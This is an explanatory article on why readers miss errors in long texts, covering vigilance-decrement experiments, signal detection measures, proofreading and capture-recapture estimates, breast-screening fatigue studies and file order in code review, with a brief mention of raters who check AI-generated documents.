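# Why readers miss errors in long texts: the vigilance decrement, proofreading and the checking of AI-generated documents

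## What checking a long text involves and how it is measured

Error detection in reading means finding what is wrong with a text by reading through it. Proofreaders, editors, auditors and peer reviewers do this, as do raters, whose judgments of AI outputs developers use to evaluate or train a model. Two groups of researchers have studied why they miss errors. Vigilance researchers study people who monitor something for a long time and tend to detect less as they go on, which is called the vigilance decrement. Reading researchers study how a person who reads for meaning can miss an error in the first paragraph, long before fatigue sets in. Shalev writes in *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking* that people can easily find a misspelled word when they have only one sentence to check, but have more trouble when they have to go through a long text.

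"Error" covers several things that ask quite different work of a reader. This invented notice from a town council has five of them:

> In March the council tested the drinking water at twelve schools. Lead, a metal lighter than aluminium, can enter water from old pipes. Staff took one sample form each school before lessons began, and a labratory measured the lead in it. Two samples were above the legal limit. The council has written to parents at all ten schools that it tested, and it will repeat the tests in June.

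"Labratory" is a nonword error, which a reader who knows the spelling can spot without understanding the rest of the notice. "Form" for "from" is a wrong-word error. "Form" is a real word, so the reader has to see that it doesn't fit the sentence. The remark about aluminium is false but correctly spelled and grammatical, so the reader needs outside knowledge, that lead is heavy, to catch it. The "ten schools" of the last sentence contradict the "twelve" of the first. Neither number looks odd on its own, so the reader has to remember the first one for four sentences here, and perhaps for forty pages in a long report. Finally, the notice never names the two schools with too much lead. This omission leaves no word on the page to check, so only a reader with some idea of what parents should learn from such a notice will catch it.

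Whether all five errors fall within a checker's job depends on how the job is defined. In *What impacts success in proofreading?*, Mouthaan and Vitello (2022) distinguish a narrow sense of proofreading, correcting spelling, punctuation and grammar against a standard, from a broad one that also covers content, factual accuracy, sentence structure and logic. By the narrow definition, someone who corrects two words in the notice has done the job. The false statement and the contradiction are meaning-level errors, which Mouthaan and Vitello point out require the checker to remember earlier text, interpret meaning and integrate separate parts.

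### The steps from error to report

To report the contradiction about the schools, a reader must attend to the passage, register the words actually printed, build a meaning from them, recall the earlier passage that conflicts with it, compare the two, and decide to mark the place. To report the false statement about lead, the reader must recall general knowledge instead of an earlier passage. Detecting a nonword requires much less, because its letters don't match any spelling the reader knows.

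A reader can miss an error at any of these steps. They may look at "ten schools" while thinking about something else. They may read "form" as "from", or take "a metal lighter than aluminium" to mean little more than "some metal". They may have forgotten the number twelve, or remember it but never compare it with the ten. A reader who notices the discrepancy may assume that two schools dropped out, and read on.

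The chance of a report is the product of the conditional chances:

P(report) = P(attend) × P(register) × P(build) × P(retrieve) × P(compare) × P(mark)

Each term after the first is the chance of success at that step given success at all the steps before it. This is the chain rule of probability, so the steps need not be independent. Suppose, with invented figures, that the six chances for a distant contradiction are 0.95, 0.98, 0.90, 0.60, 0.90 and 0.85. The reader then reports only 38% of such contradictions, although five of the six steps work at least 85% of the time. Perfect attention would raise this to only 40%, while improving retrieval from 0.60 to 0.80 would raise it to 51%, so the benefit of a remedy depends heavily on which step it improves.

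Real reading is less orderly than this sequence. Expectations about meaning affect which words readers register, and readers go back over the text. The sequence is most useful for keeping track of where detection can fail, but when a reader leaves an error unmarked, we can't tell which step failed. Winograd and Johnston (1980) met this problem in *Comprehension Monitoring and the Error Detection Paradigm*, when they asked schoolchildren to read short stories that each contained one out-of-place sentence. They listed twelve reasons why a reader might not report such an error, many of them from earlier work by Baker and Markman. Some readers lack the background knowledge or cannot recall the inconsistent information. Others draw an inference that removes the discrepancy, or give the words a different meaning. Still others notice the error but don't report it, because they assume the writer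 slipped, expect later text to explain it, or hesitate to criticise the experimenter. Many of these reasons may stem from a general trust that writers mean to be truthful, relevant and clear.

### Why the number of misses is usually unknown

The hit rate is the share of real errors that a reader detects, and the miss rate is the share that the reader overlooks. Calculating either requires the total number of errors, which nobody knows for an ordinary document. A proofreader who returns thirty corrections may have caught thirty of thirty-one errors or thirty of ninety.

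In 1975, the mathematician George Pólya proposed a way to estimate the total number of errors in a text. Two people read the same text; one finds *a* errors, the other finds *b*, and *c* errors are on both lists. The total is then roughly *ab/c*. If the readers detect errors with probabilities *p* and *q*, and the text has *e* errors, then *a* ≈ *pe* and *b* ≈ *qe*. If they work independently, *c* ≈ *pqe*, so *ab/c* ≈ *e*. For example, lists of 30 and 24 errors with 18 in common give an estimate of 40, of which the readers have found 36. Pólya's argument lacked a proof, which Klazar (2025) supplied in *Cardinalities in proofreading*. He showed that, for independent readers with fixed detection probabilities, the estimate is almost always close to the true total when there are enough errors. For two readers who each catch 60% of errors, his bound cannot establish how likely the estimate is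 to be within 10% of the true total until the text has about 28,000 errors, though the estimate may well be that accurate with fewer.

The more serious problem is that Pólya's formula assumes every error is equally easy to find, which the council notice already gives reason to doubt. Suppose a document contains 50 misspellings and 50 contradictions, and each reader has a 0.9 chance of catching any given misspelling but only a 0.1 chance of catching any given contradiction. On average, each reader finds 50 errors, 41 of which the other also finds. Pólya's formula then gives a total of about 61 errors. The two readers have found 59 between them, so the formula implies that two are left, but 41 remain, nearly all of them contradictions. *Confidence in Page Algorithm*, a document from Distributed Proofreaders, a volunteer project that turns scanned books into e-books, warns of this underestimate.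 According to the note *hazards of optimal proofreading*, the conclusions of a 1982 model by Yang, Wackerly and Rosalsky for deciding when to stop rereading can likewise be "extremely misleading" if some misprints are easier to detect than others.

Software engineers predict how many defects an inspection has missed using related methods, which biologists first devised to count animals. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) remark in *A Comprehensive Evaluation* that few studies compare the prediction with the actual number. According to *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models*, such estimates are known to be occasionally far too high or far too low. Agreement between two readers is therefore poor evidence that a long document is free of errors, because both may miss the same kinds of error.

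### Planted errors

Because the total number of natural errors in a text is unknown, experimenters add errors of their own. They record where they put each one in a text they believe to be sound, give it to readers who do not know those places, and count how many planted errors each reader misses. The result can also be used to estimate the number of natural errors. A reader who finds 12 of 20 planted errors has a hit rate of 60%, so if the same reader finds 30 natural ones, the text probably had about 50. This estimate is reliable only to the extent that the planted errors are as hard to find as the natural ones. Software testers began using this method in the 1970s by seeding programs with bugs.

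So the choice of errors matters a great deal. Winograd and Johnston list eight kinds that an experimenter might use, including spelling errors, unclear pronouns, inconsistencies, disorganised passages and omissions, and they add that severity and position in the text need the same care. One of their own planted errors was a sentence about a teacher that was meant to be out of place, but some children assumed she taught Sunday school, so the story made sense to them. If a supposedly sound sentence in the base text contains an error that the experimenter didn't plant, a reader who catches it is scored as raising a false alarm.

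The reader's goal is harder to control. Someone reading for the main idea may reasonably judge that one stray sentence does not affect it, but the experimenter will still record a miss. Winograd and Johnston also distrust follow-up questions, because asking whether any sentence was out of place suggests that one was. Experimenters can avoid these questions by having readers mark the text as they read, but they still have to tell readers what counts as an error.

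Raters of AI-generated documents may give a long document a single score without marking any errors. An experimenter can plant errors to find out whether they lower the score, but cannot tell from the score alone which errors the rater saw.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Even when the number of errors in a text is known, the hit rate is not enough, since a reader who marks every sentence finds every faulty one. Measuring performance also requires the false-alarm rate, which is the share of correct material that the reader marks as wrong. Signal detection theory uses both rates to measure separately how well a reader distinguishes errors from correct text and how readily the reader marks text as wrong. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, call this separation the theory's main contribution to psychology.

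The idea is that each sentence gives the reader some degree of suspicion. Faulty sentences give more on average, but the two distributions overlap, and the reader marks whatever exceeds a certain level. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in units of standard deviation. The criterion, c, is the distance of the marking level from the point midway between them. With H for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate,

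d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

where z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.02) is about −2.05. A d′ of zero means that the reader cannot tell faulty from sound at all. A positive c means a lean towards leaving things unmarked.

In an invented example, a reader checks 100 faulty and 900 sound sentences early in a session and an equivalent set later.

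| | Early | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty sentences marked (of 100) | 60 | 45 |
| Sound sentences marked (of 900) | 18 | 8 |
| Hit rate | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.020 | 0.009 |
| d′ | 2.31 | 2.24 |
| c | 0.90 | 1.25 |

The reader detects a quarter fewer errors in the later part, but d′ has hardly changed, while c has risen. The two formulas together give z(H) = d′/2 − c, so the effect of each change can be calculated separately. With the early d′ and the later c, the reader would mark about 46 faulty sentences, and with the later d′ and the early c, about 59. Nearly all of the loss therefore comes from greater reluctance to mark. If the 45 hits had come with 42 false alarms instead of 8, d′ would have fallen to about 1.55 and c would have stayed at 0.90, so the loss would have come from a poorer ability to tell faulty sentences from sound ones. An employer who looked only at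 the marks would think the reader had improved, since 77% of the early marks were right and 85% of the later ones.

The right remedy depends on which change has occurred. A reader who has grown reluctant to mark errors can recover hits by marking anything doubtful, but false alarms will return to their earlier level. A reader who has become worse at telling sentences with errors from correct ones would have to raise many more false alarms to get back to 60 hits. Stanislaw and Todorov similarly note that, for factory inspectors, a remedy for one condition would fail in the other.

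Still, c is calculated from the reader's marks, and a rise in it need not mean that the reader has become more cautious. If the early reader skipped a quarter of the sentences, hits would fall to 45 and false alarms to 13 or 14. That gives a d′ of about 2.04 and a c of about 1.15, so a lapse of attention alone would register partly as greater caution.

According to Stanislaw and Todorov, d′ is independent of the criterion only if both distributions are normal and have the same standard deviation. They consider the assumption of equal standard deviations particularly doubtful, and it can be tested only if readers rate their confidence instead of just marking errors. A shift as small as 0.07 in d′ is therefore not worth interpreting. Rates of exactly 0 or 1 are also a problem because their z values are infinite, and a careful reader of a short text may well have no false alarms. A common correction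 is to add 0.5 to the counts of hits and false alarms and 1 to the numbers of faulty and sound items before calculating the rates.

The result also depends on the unit of counting. If the same 18 false alarms are counted against 18,000 words rather than 900 sentences, the false-alarm rate is 0.001 and the early d′ rises from 2.31 to 3.34 with no change in the reader, so values from studies that count differently are not comparable. For omissions, the calculation mostly cannot be done. An experimenter can delete ten necessary statements and count how many a reader asks for, but there is no false-alarm rate because there is no definite number of things that a document rightly leaves out.

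## Why detection falls during long monitoring tasks

In 1943 the British air force commissioned the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its airborne radar operators were missing German submarines, according to the review *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025). He simulated their work in a laboratory task called the Clock Test and published the results in 1948. According to Shalev, participants watched a six-inch pointer move round a plain white surface in equal steps, one every second, and had to report when it skipped a step. The pointer skipped twelve times in 20 minutes, or about once in every hundred movements, though Gizmodo gives the rate as twelve per half-hour.

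Participants watched for one hour, for two hours, or for two half-hours with a half-hour break between them. Detection dropped steeply after the first half-hour and stayed low for the rest of the watch. The historical review *The vigilance decrement* (2025) reprints detection curves from three laboratories, all for displays with about 30 signals an hour. In one, detection falls from about 85% to 75%. In the other two, it falls to a little above 50%, from roughly 67% over 120 minutes and from roughly 72% over 80 minutes. These curves are group averages, and individual watchers seldom follow such a smooth one. Some studies find no decline at all.

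Mackworth also varied the conditions. The half-hour break restored detection fully. In another version, participants who watched the clock for two hours while waiting for a telephone call detected fewer signals overall because of the waiting, but detection rose sharply when a single message after an hour encouraged them to try harder. Other participants had a second display, on which an aircraft supposedly entered a danger zone after an hour. Instructions to be on high alert at that point and to expect more signals made no difference.

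Shalev interprets the telephone message as motivation. *The vigilance decrement* groups it with the break as an interruption, and adds that simply urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. Because the message both interrupted and encouraged people, the result can't show which of the two helped. The danger-zone result counts against the idea that watchers only need to know when a moment is important.

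### What makes the decline steeper

In this research, an event is anything the observer has to judge, whether or not it is a signal. *The vigilance decrement* describes experiments from 1979 in which Raja Parasuraman varied the rate of events and the demand on memory independently. Listeners heard either 15 or 30 sounds a minute for three blocks of 15 minutes. Some heard bursts of noise and had to detect a tone inside some of them, so each sound contained everything they needed for the judgment. Others heard tones and had to detect slightly louder ones, which they could do only by remembering how loud earlier tones had been. Hits and false alarms fell in all four groups, but sensitivity fell only in the group that had to rely on memory at the faster rate. Parasuraman then tested pairs of flashing lights. Sensitivity fell when the signal was a dimming of both lights, which again requires a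 remembered standard, but not when one light was dimmer than the other.

*The vigilance decrement* suggests that repeating an event may dull the response to anything very similar, such as a slightly louder tone in a series of tones. This, rather than memory, may be why detection falls.

Parasuraman's combination of speed and memory load can't simply be carried over to long documents. A reader checking page 40 against page 3 does need a remembered standard, but text consists of symbols, and the effect of speed depends on what is being judged. A 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues covered 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies. Sensitivity fell in the great majority of them, and the average loss was 0.73 on a scale similar to standard deviations. When observers judged physical properties such as brightness against memory, the predicted loss grew from near zero at the slowest event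 rates to about 1.0 at the fastest. But when they judged letters, digits or other symbols against memory, a faster rate slightly reduced the loss.

Weak signals also seem to worsen the decline in detection. In a 1983 experiment by Nuechterlein, Parasuraman and Jiang, observers watched a stream of blurred digits for zeros, and their sensitivity fell within the first five minutes of a ten-minute task. *A Critical Examination of the Research and Theoretical Underpinnings* (Fraulini, Hancock and colleagues, 2017) cites this result. It also acknowledges that signal strength did not significantly predict the loss of sensitivity in See's meta-analysis, although later work by the same group supported an effect. It is unclear whether such fast declines are the same phenomenon as Mackworth's slow one, and Shalev leaves the question open.

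There is less evidence on uncertainty about when or where a signal will come. In 1968 Jane Mackworth compared the stepping clock with one whose hand moved continuously and occasionally paused for an instant. Observers can use the steps to time their looks, but a pause can come at any moment. Sensitivity fell only with the continuous hand. The British psychologist Donald Broadbent later generalised from the literature in a similar way, grouping brief signals at unexpected times with fast event rates as conditions for a loss of sensitivity. Detection can fall even when observers know where a signal will appear, as they did with the displays used to produce the three laboratory curves.

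Broadbent also concluded that detection doesn't decline when signals stay in place until someone notices them. Printed errors stay in place, and readers set their own pace. According to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, people do better at vigilance tasks when they control the speed. Both conditions should make checking a text easier than watching Mackworth's clock. In practice, though, a printed error may act more like a brief signal, because most readers look at a line once and move on.

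### What declines

Detection could fall because of lower sensitivity, a stricter criterion or lapses of attention. Researchers have argued about this since 1963, when two studies reached opposite conclusions. Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found a stricter criterion and no loss of sensitivity. Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor found a loss of sensitivity, even with a forced-choice procedure, where the observer has to choose an answer every time, so reluctance to respond can't explain the misses.

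By 1977 the evidence favoured a stricter criterion, rather than a loss of sensitivity, as the explanation for the decline in detection. John Swets, one of the developers of signal detection theory, concluded that observers consistently become stricter over time about what they report as a signal, and that this often accounts for the whole decline. Where sensitivity (d′) did fall significantly, it fell by about 20%. See's meta-analysis later shifted the evidence back towards a loss of sensitivity.

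In 2016 Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued that many of the reported losses of sensitivity are artefacts. Most vigilance tasks are so easy that people make almost no false alarms. When observers become stricter about reporting a signal, hits and false alarms should both fall, but a false-alarm rate already at zero can't. Only the hit rate falls, so the calculated sensitivity falls too.

Suppose, for example, that a reader has a true d′ of 4 throughout, and that the criterion c rises from 0.8 to 1.4. Out of 100 faulty sentences, the reader marks about 88 early on and 73 later. Out of 100 sound sentences, the reader is expected to mark 0.3 at first and 0.03 later, so the experimenter will probably count no false alarms in either period. With the usual correction for zero counts, the calculated d′ drops from about 3.7 to 3.2, although the reader's ability hasn't changed. In simulations by McCarley,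 Yamani and Gyles, an index called A′, which many vigilance studies use, fell whenever the criterion moved away from neutral, while measures with a correction for extreme counts were less affected.

Thomson and colleagues tested their argument with words, which made the task closer to reading. Online participants watched a series of single words for about 12 minutes and responded only to four-legged animals, such as "llama" or "squirrel". Each word stayed on the screen for a fifth of a second, and the next came about a second later. In the standard version, 10 of every 100 words were four-legged animals and the rest were everyday nouns such as "apple" or "phone". The other version replaced 10 of those nouns with lures, which were creatures without four legs, such as "canary" and "lobster". The lures were meant to provoke false alarms, so that any fall in their number would be visible. When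 the researchers analysed all the words, both groups became stricter and less sensitive over time. When they compared only the four-legged animals with the lures, the criterion still became stricter but sensitivity no longer fell.

Fraulini and colleagues objected that the lures change the task. With three kinds of word, a participant may use one criterion to separate lures from everyday nouns and another to separate lures from signals, and there are three possible values of sensitivity. A calculation that leaves out 80 words in every 100 ignores material that participants still had to process and that may have tired them. Very low false-alarm rates distort estimates of the criterion as well as sensitivity, so they do not justify trusting one measure and rejecting the other. Nobody knew where the online participants had done the task or who was with them.

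These are good reasons for caution about the experiment, but they are weaker objections to the statistical argument. Fraulini and colleagues partly accept that argument's basic point and acknowledge that a stricter criterion may contribute to the decline.

Several of the same researchers then repeated the word task in a laboratory with 130 students, 67 on the standard version and 63 on the version with lures (Claypoole, Neigel and colleagues, 2018, *Can Vigilance Tasks Be Administered Online?*). Hits and false alarms fell and responses slowed, much as they had online. On the version with lures, hits dropped sharply, then partly recovered after the third of five periods. Unlike in the original study, sensitivity rose over the session, as measured by both d′ and A′. The criterion also became stricter. Higher sensitivity should produce more hits, so the stricter criterion must have cancelled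 that gain and also caused the decline. Lapses of attention alone wouldn't explain these results, because they lower d′.

This result is the most relevant one here for someone checking text, but the task is still very different from reading a document. A person needs no context to decide whether a llama has four legs, and no word in the series depends on the one before. The result is therefore some evidence about readiness to respond to words, but almost none about whether a tired reader still compares one passage with another.

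#### Curves that separate three causes

Researchers can get around the problem of false alarms by varying the strength of the signal and plotting how often people respond at each strength. A stricter criterion moves the curve sideways, because people need a stronger signal before they respond. A loss of sensitivity makes the curve less steep. Lapses lower its top, because people who aren't attending miss even the most obvious signals. *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement* (McCarley and Yamani, 2021) compared such curves for the first and last blocks of a visual task with 99 young adults and found evidence of all three changes.

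The evidence for lost sensitivity has held up least well of the three. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* cites later studies that used the same method and found that only the criterion and lapses reliably predicted the decline. In one case, researchers applied the method to data from a large earlier study that had reported lost sensitivity, and found lapses instead.

A conference abstract by Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026), *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, supports the same conclusion. Participants saw a stream of images, 90% of which lasted 1.64 seconds and 10% of which lasted 2.04 seconds, and judged each one as short or long. In most vigilance tasks, a person who doesn't respond may have decided there was no signal or may not have been paying attention. This task required an answer to every image, so the researchers could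 count failures to respond separately. Over blocks of about five minutes, participants made fewer reports of long images, both correct and incorrect. The criterion rose significantly, by an estimated 0.068 for each step in time, while the estimated fall in d′ of 0.022 was not significant. Failures to respond increased, but they did not cause the change in criterion.

Sensitivity may have fallen despite the non-significant result, since a standard error of 0.020 is compatible with a fall in d′ of about 0.06 per step. Even then, the criterion would account for roughly two-thirds of the decline, because a change in d′ affects the hit rate only half as much as an equal change in c. The abstract gives no sample size, and judging durations isn't much like reading.

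The evidence from these studies is strongest for a stricter criterion as part of the decline. Studies designed to detect lapses also find them. Sensitivity probably does fall in some tasks, since low false-alarm rates can't explain the 1963 forced-choice result, but the size of the fall is hard to trust in any study with few false alarms.

Observers may become stricter simply because they learn how rare signals are. In 1978 the psychologist Angus Craig reanalysed 30 published studies and found that participants tended to begin by reporting more signals than there were, then reduced their reports towards the true number. If this explanation is right, part of the decline comes from poor training, because someone who already knows how often signals occur has less to adjust. Whether rarity itself raises the miss rate (the prevalence effect) is a separate question from how time on task affects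 detection.

### Competing explanations

Resource depletion is one of the most widely cited explanations of the decrement. According to this explanation, monitoring is hard work that uses up mental capacity faster than the observer can replenish it. The mindlessness account is nearly the opposite: monitoring is so monotonous that people withdraw their attention and carry on by routine. In the opportunity-cost model, capacity stays constant, and people compare, mostly without noticing, the value of continuing with the value of doing something else. Capacity is also constant in resource-control theory, which Thomson and colleagues proposed in 2015. In this theory, the mind wanders by default and control over attention weakens with time, so more and more capacity goes to unrelated thoughts.

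The theories are loosely stated, and some of the predictions below are inferences from them.

| Explanation | Breaks | Motivation | Easy, monotonous tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource depletion | Help if they are long enough for recovery | Helps little once capacity is low | Little decline |
| Mindlessness | Help by interrupting the routine, even if short | Helps if it makes the task more engaging | Steep decline |
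| Opportunity cost | Help if they make returning to the task more attractive | Helps while the reward outweighs the alternatives | Steep decline if something better is available |
| Resource control | Help if they restore control over attention | Helps, because the capacity is still there | Little decline, because the task needs little capacity |

Grier, Warm and colleagues (2003) tested the mindlessness account in *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness*. Sixty-four students played factory inspectors for 50 minutes. They saw 20 images of parts a minute, each showing a large dot with a smaller one on either side. In 5% of the images, one of the small dots was too far from the large dot, which meant the part was damaged. Half the students pressed a key for each damaged part. The others pressed it for each good part and did not press it for damaged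 ones, a procedure that earlier researchers had designed to make responding routine and mindless.

Students rated the two versions almost equally demanding, near the upper end of a workload scale and far above a simple card-sorting task. If the routine version had really encouraged mindlessness, it should have felt less demanding. The students were more distressed than the general population, and in both versions they worried more about their own performance as the session went on. Detection declined in both versions, but less in the routine one, which was meant to promote mindlessness.

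This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people do such tasks without thinking. It is weaker evidence for depletion, which Grier and colleagues favour mainly because the rival account failed. The students rated workload only once, at the end, and a task may feel demanding because people have to keep returning their attention to it. Their engagement also ended up well below the norm, but the opportunity-cost model predicts that too. The physiological evidence does not settle the question either. Fraulini and colleagues point out that blood flow in the brain slows during vigilance tasks, and slows more in tasks that load memory. That could mean that the brain is running short of something, or that people are putting in less effort.

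Depletion easily explains why Mackworth's half-hour break restored performance. It is harder to explain the effect of his telephone message by depletion, because detection rose sharply without any rest. A 1958 experiment by H. M. Jenkins poses a similar problem, since 30-second interruptions every five minutes markedly reduced the decline, though supporters of depletion could reply that frequent short rests prevent capacity from running low. Rewards also improve performance, but only briefly, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. Theories that assume constant capacity can easily account for the improvement, but they must also explain why it fades. One explanation, based on the opportunity-cost model, is that the reward soon loses its appeal, which is plausible but would fit almost any result. Another proposal is that brain cells draw on a limited energy reserve when a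 task seems worth the effort. This would explain both the improvement and its end, but researchers have yet to show that such reserves cause changes in vigilance.

The evidence on task difficulty is mixed. Some experiments find a steeper decline on more demanding tasks, as the depletion account predicts. Others find that people do better on an undemanding task when they also have a second task, or when there is more variety, which fits the mindlessness account. One recent study found a marked decline under both low and high mental load and none under moderate load, but the result doesn't always replicate. If it holds, a checker's attention could decline with both a list of names and a dense contract, for different reasons. Resource-control theory has some initial support from evidence that control over attention weakens as a task goes on. People also report unrelated thoughts more often over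 time, but the mindlessness account predicts that too.

The psychologist Peter Hancock has argued that the decrement is largely a product of the laboratory, where experimenters impose a tedious task that few people would choose to continue. Yet researchers have found similar declines among drivers of automated cars and in surveillance and military monitoring. People doing these tasks have to wait for something to happen, whereas readers set their own pace and can reread.

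## Whether proofreaders and professional checkers get worse as they go on

People who check documents set their own pace and can look again. Their material also has meaning and changes from line to line, which may hold their attention better than a clock does, so any decline should be milder. But when Broadbent tested signals that stayed on display until someone noticed them, response times became more variable, although the average didn't rise. Occasional slow responses could still cause misses when a reader looks at each line only once.

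Self-pacing also makes a decline harder to interpret, because a tired reader can hurry, while someone doing a vigilance task can't change its pace. If a reader misses more errors on page 40 than on page 4, fatigue may have made them worse at spotting errors in the time they spend. They may also be spending less time on each page because they want to finish, or their criterion may have become stricter, so that they leave doubtful passages unmarked. The errors on page 40 may also be harder to find.

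### Proofreading fifteen pages

Ahr (1959) tested this directly with text in a master's thesis at the University of New Mexico, *The Influence of Error Density on Error Detection Efficiency*. He asked 216 students to proofread a 15-page extract from a book about Canada within a normal class period. He planted typing errors by dropping a letter ("yor" for "your"), swapping two neighbouring letters or replacing a letter ("wark" for "work"). The students marked each error with an X and could go through the text only once. Six groups of 36 read the same text with different numbers of errors, from about one to 24 a page.

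| Errors in each five pages | Detected, pages 1–5 | Detected, pages 6–10 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 68.8% | 72.7% |
| 9 | 66.3% | 80.2% |
| 15 | 87.1% | 69.8% |
| 30 | 84.4% | 87.8% |
| 60 | 85.6% | 85.0% |
| 120 | 81.2% | 77.4% |

Detection rose in three groups and fell in three. If each group counts equally, the average was 78.9% for the first five pages and 78.8% for the next five. The large swings in the groups with 9 and 15 errors probably have more to do with which errors were on those pages than with any change in how well people read. Ahr placed the errors at random, and everyone in a group saw the same ones. With 15 errors in five pages, a single error that almost everybody overlooks lowers the group's score by nearly seven percentage points.

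For the last five pages, Ahr split each group into three and gave the subgroups 6, 30 or 120 errors, regardless of how many they had seen before. On average, the students found 75% of the errors when there were 6, 74% when there were 30 and 80% when there were 120. The 75% is higher than the group with six errors per five pages had scored earlier, the 74% is well below the earlier results for 30 errors, and the 80% is between the two earlier results for 120, so the scores don't show the steady decline that a tiring reader would produce.

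The students showed no clear sign of a stricter criterion either. They marked 533 correct words as errors in the first five pages and 496 in the next five, or about two and a half per student each time. Ahr didn't test this small difference for significance.

The number of errors affected detection more than their position did. Over the first ten pages, readers caught 71% of the errors in the group with the fewest, 86% in the group with 30 per five pages, and 79% in the group with 120. Ahr thought that readers who meet few errors stop expecting them. He also suggested that the texts with the most errors took longer to read, so fatigue might explain the lower rate in the group with 120. But he didn't record reading times, and that group was already slightly behind the groups with 30 and 60 in the first five pages.

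The thesis gives no good evidence that students generally get worse at finding typing errors over a class period. It can't show what happens after two hours, or when the reader also has to check facts and arguments.

### Breast screening

Studies of breast screening cover longer sessions and involve professionals who know that a missed cancer could be fatal. In England, two qualified readers examine each woman's mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) and decide whether to recall her for further tests. They usually work through batches of about 40 women. If vigilance declines during a batch, two readers who follow the same order will both be least alert for the same women. If one of them reads the batch in reverse order, they should miss different cancers and find more between them.

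Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, tested this idea in a randomised trial with 360 readers at 46 screening centres. Software randomly assigned each batch to be read in the same order or in opposite orders, and the analysis included about 1.2 million women. Readers detected cancer in 0.88% of women when they worked in opposite orders and 0.87% when they worked in the same order. They disagreed about equally often in both groups. At most centres the second reader could look up the first reader's decision, which might have hidden a benefit, but opposite orders showed no benefit at the 16 centres that concealed the first decision.

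Reversing the order can help only if vigilance declines, so the result is indirect evidence that it didn't decline much. The researchers therefore also did an unplanned analysis of the first reader's decisions by position in the batch. The odds of detecting a cancer were 0.987 times as high at the 40th case as at the first (95% confidence interval 0.929 to 1.048). Forty cases take 20 to 30 minutes, by which time most of the decline in laboratory tasks has usually happened. According to Ahr, Mackworth's watchers detected 84.3% of signals in their first half-hour and 74.2% in their second, a relative loss of 12%. The screening data make a loss of more than about 7% in the odds of detection over 40 cases unlikely.

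The first reader's recall rate fell from 6.4% of women at the start of a batch to 4.6% by the 40th case. Since readers found about as many cancers throughout, most of the extra recalls at the start were false alarms.

Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and Vigilance in Medical Experts Detecting Breast Cancer*, used data from the same trial to follow readers for up to 200 cases without a break, which they defined as a gap of at least 20 minutes between decisions. At the median of 36 seconds a case, 200 cases take two hours. The estimated recall rate fell from 4.66% at the start to 3.24% at the 200th case, and the average time per case fell from 73.7 to 55.1 seconds. These recall rates come from a model that adjusts for the women's age and screening history, so they aren't directly comparable with the rates given earlier in this section.

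The researchers ruled out two other explanations for these trends. One was that women examined late in a session had clearer images, but the same trends appeared among readers who worked through the batches backwards. The other was that fast readers who recall few women chose longer sessions, making the later cases look quicker, but the trends remained when the researchers compared only sessions of similar length.

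One study found no significant change in cancer detection as readers worked through more cases, and concluded that there was no vigilance decrement. For every five further cases, the odds of detecting a cancer were multiplied by 0.998 (confidence interval 0.994 to 1.0008). Over 200 cases, that interval allows anything from a fall of about a fifth in the odds to a rise of 3%. A collapse in detection over two hours is therefore unlikely, but a moderate decline is still possible.

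A stricter criterion would also produce a modest decline in detection. In the first session of the day, the share of healthy women recalled fell from 4.7% over the first 30 cases to 3.5% after the 90th. Suppose a reader begins by detecting 80% of cancers and d′ stays constant. In the standard signal detection model, the change in criterion that produces this fall in false alarms would also lower detection to about 76%, a relative loss of 5%. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues argue that the loss may be smaller in practice, because English readers begin by recalling so many women that a stricter criterion mostly excludes those with minimal signs of cancer.

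They also describe a Norwegian study of 148 radiologists and 610,104 women, which did find a loss of this size. Over the first 100 cases, correct recalls fell by 5% and false alarms by 19%. The English researchers treat this as a partial contrast with their own result, but a 5% loss is well within their margin of error. The Norwegian estimate is uncertain too, because the researchers had no data on missed cancers and did not check whether radiologists put difficult cases aside for later.

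These results complicate one explanation of the laboratory findings. Craig's reanalysis suggested that observers become stricter as they learn how rare signals are. But the English readers each examine at least 5,000 women a year and must already know that cancer is rare, yet they still recalled fewer women as each session went on. Their recall rate began at about 5% after a break of eight hours or more, and slightly lower when the analysis also included sessions after shorter breaks. Because the decline starts again with each session, learning how rare cancer is can't explain it.

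Screening differs from reading a report in several relevant ways. Each woman's images form a separate case, so a reader at case 40 doesn't need to remember case 3. The readers are experts whose results the programme audits, and they can choose when to stop. The pattern may also differ for harder images. *Radiologist Fatigue, Experience Affect Breast Imaging Call Backs*, a news report from the Radiological Society of North America, covers a newer technique that produces hundreds of views of the breast instead of four. It suggests that fatigue may affect radiologists differently depending on their experience.

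Whether performance declines also depends on conditions in other professional work. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite a study of airport baggage screeners in which those who worked for up to an hour detected as many simulated threats as those who stopped after 20 minutes. Detection did decline over time when bags arrived at a high rate.

### File order in code review

Code review is closer to checking a document. Before a change to a program is accepted, another developer reads it and comments on any problems. Most review tools list the changed files alphabetically, and most reviewers start at the top.

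Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, tested whether this order affects what reviewers find. In an online experiment, 106 developers reviewed a change of five short files, totalling fewer than 300 lines. The researchers had planted one defect in the first file and another in the last, without telling the developers. For half the developers, they swapped the positions of these two files by renaming them, so each defect came first for some reviewers and last for others, in the same code.

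In one defect, the comment above the code said that customers at membership levels 2 to 4 got a 10% discount, but the code left out level 2. The odds of finding this defect were 64% lower when its file came last. If half of reviewers found it in the first file, about 26% would find it in the last. The other defect was a missing "break" command, which made the program run on into instructions meant for other countries. The file's position had no effect on how often reviewers found this defect.

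A reader can notice a missing command because it breaks a repeated pattern, but finding the discount error requires comparing the code with its description. An experiment with one defect of each kind can't show whether comparisons are generally the first thing reviewers get worse at late in a review.

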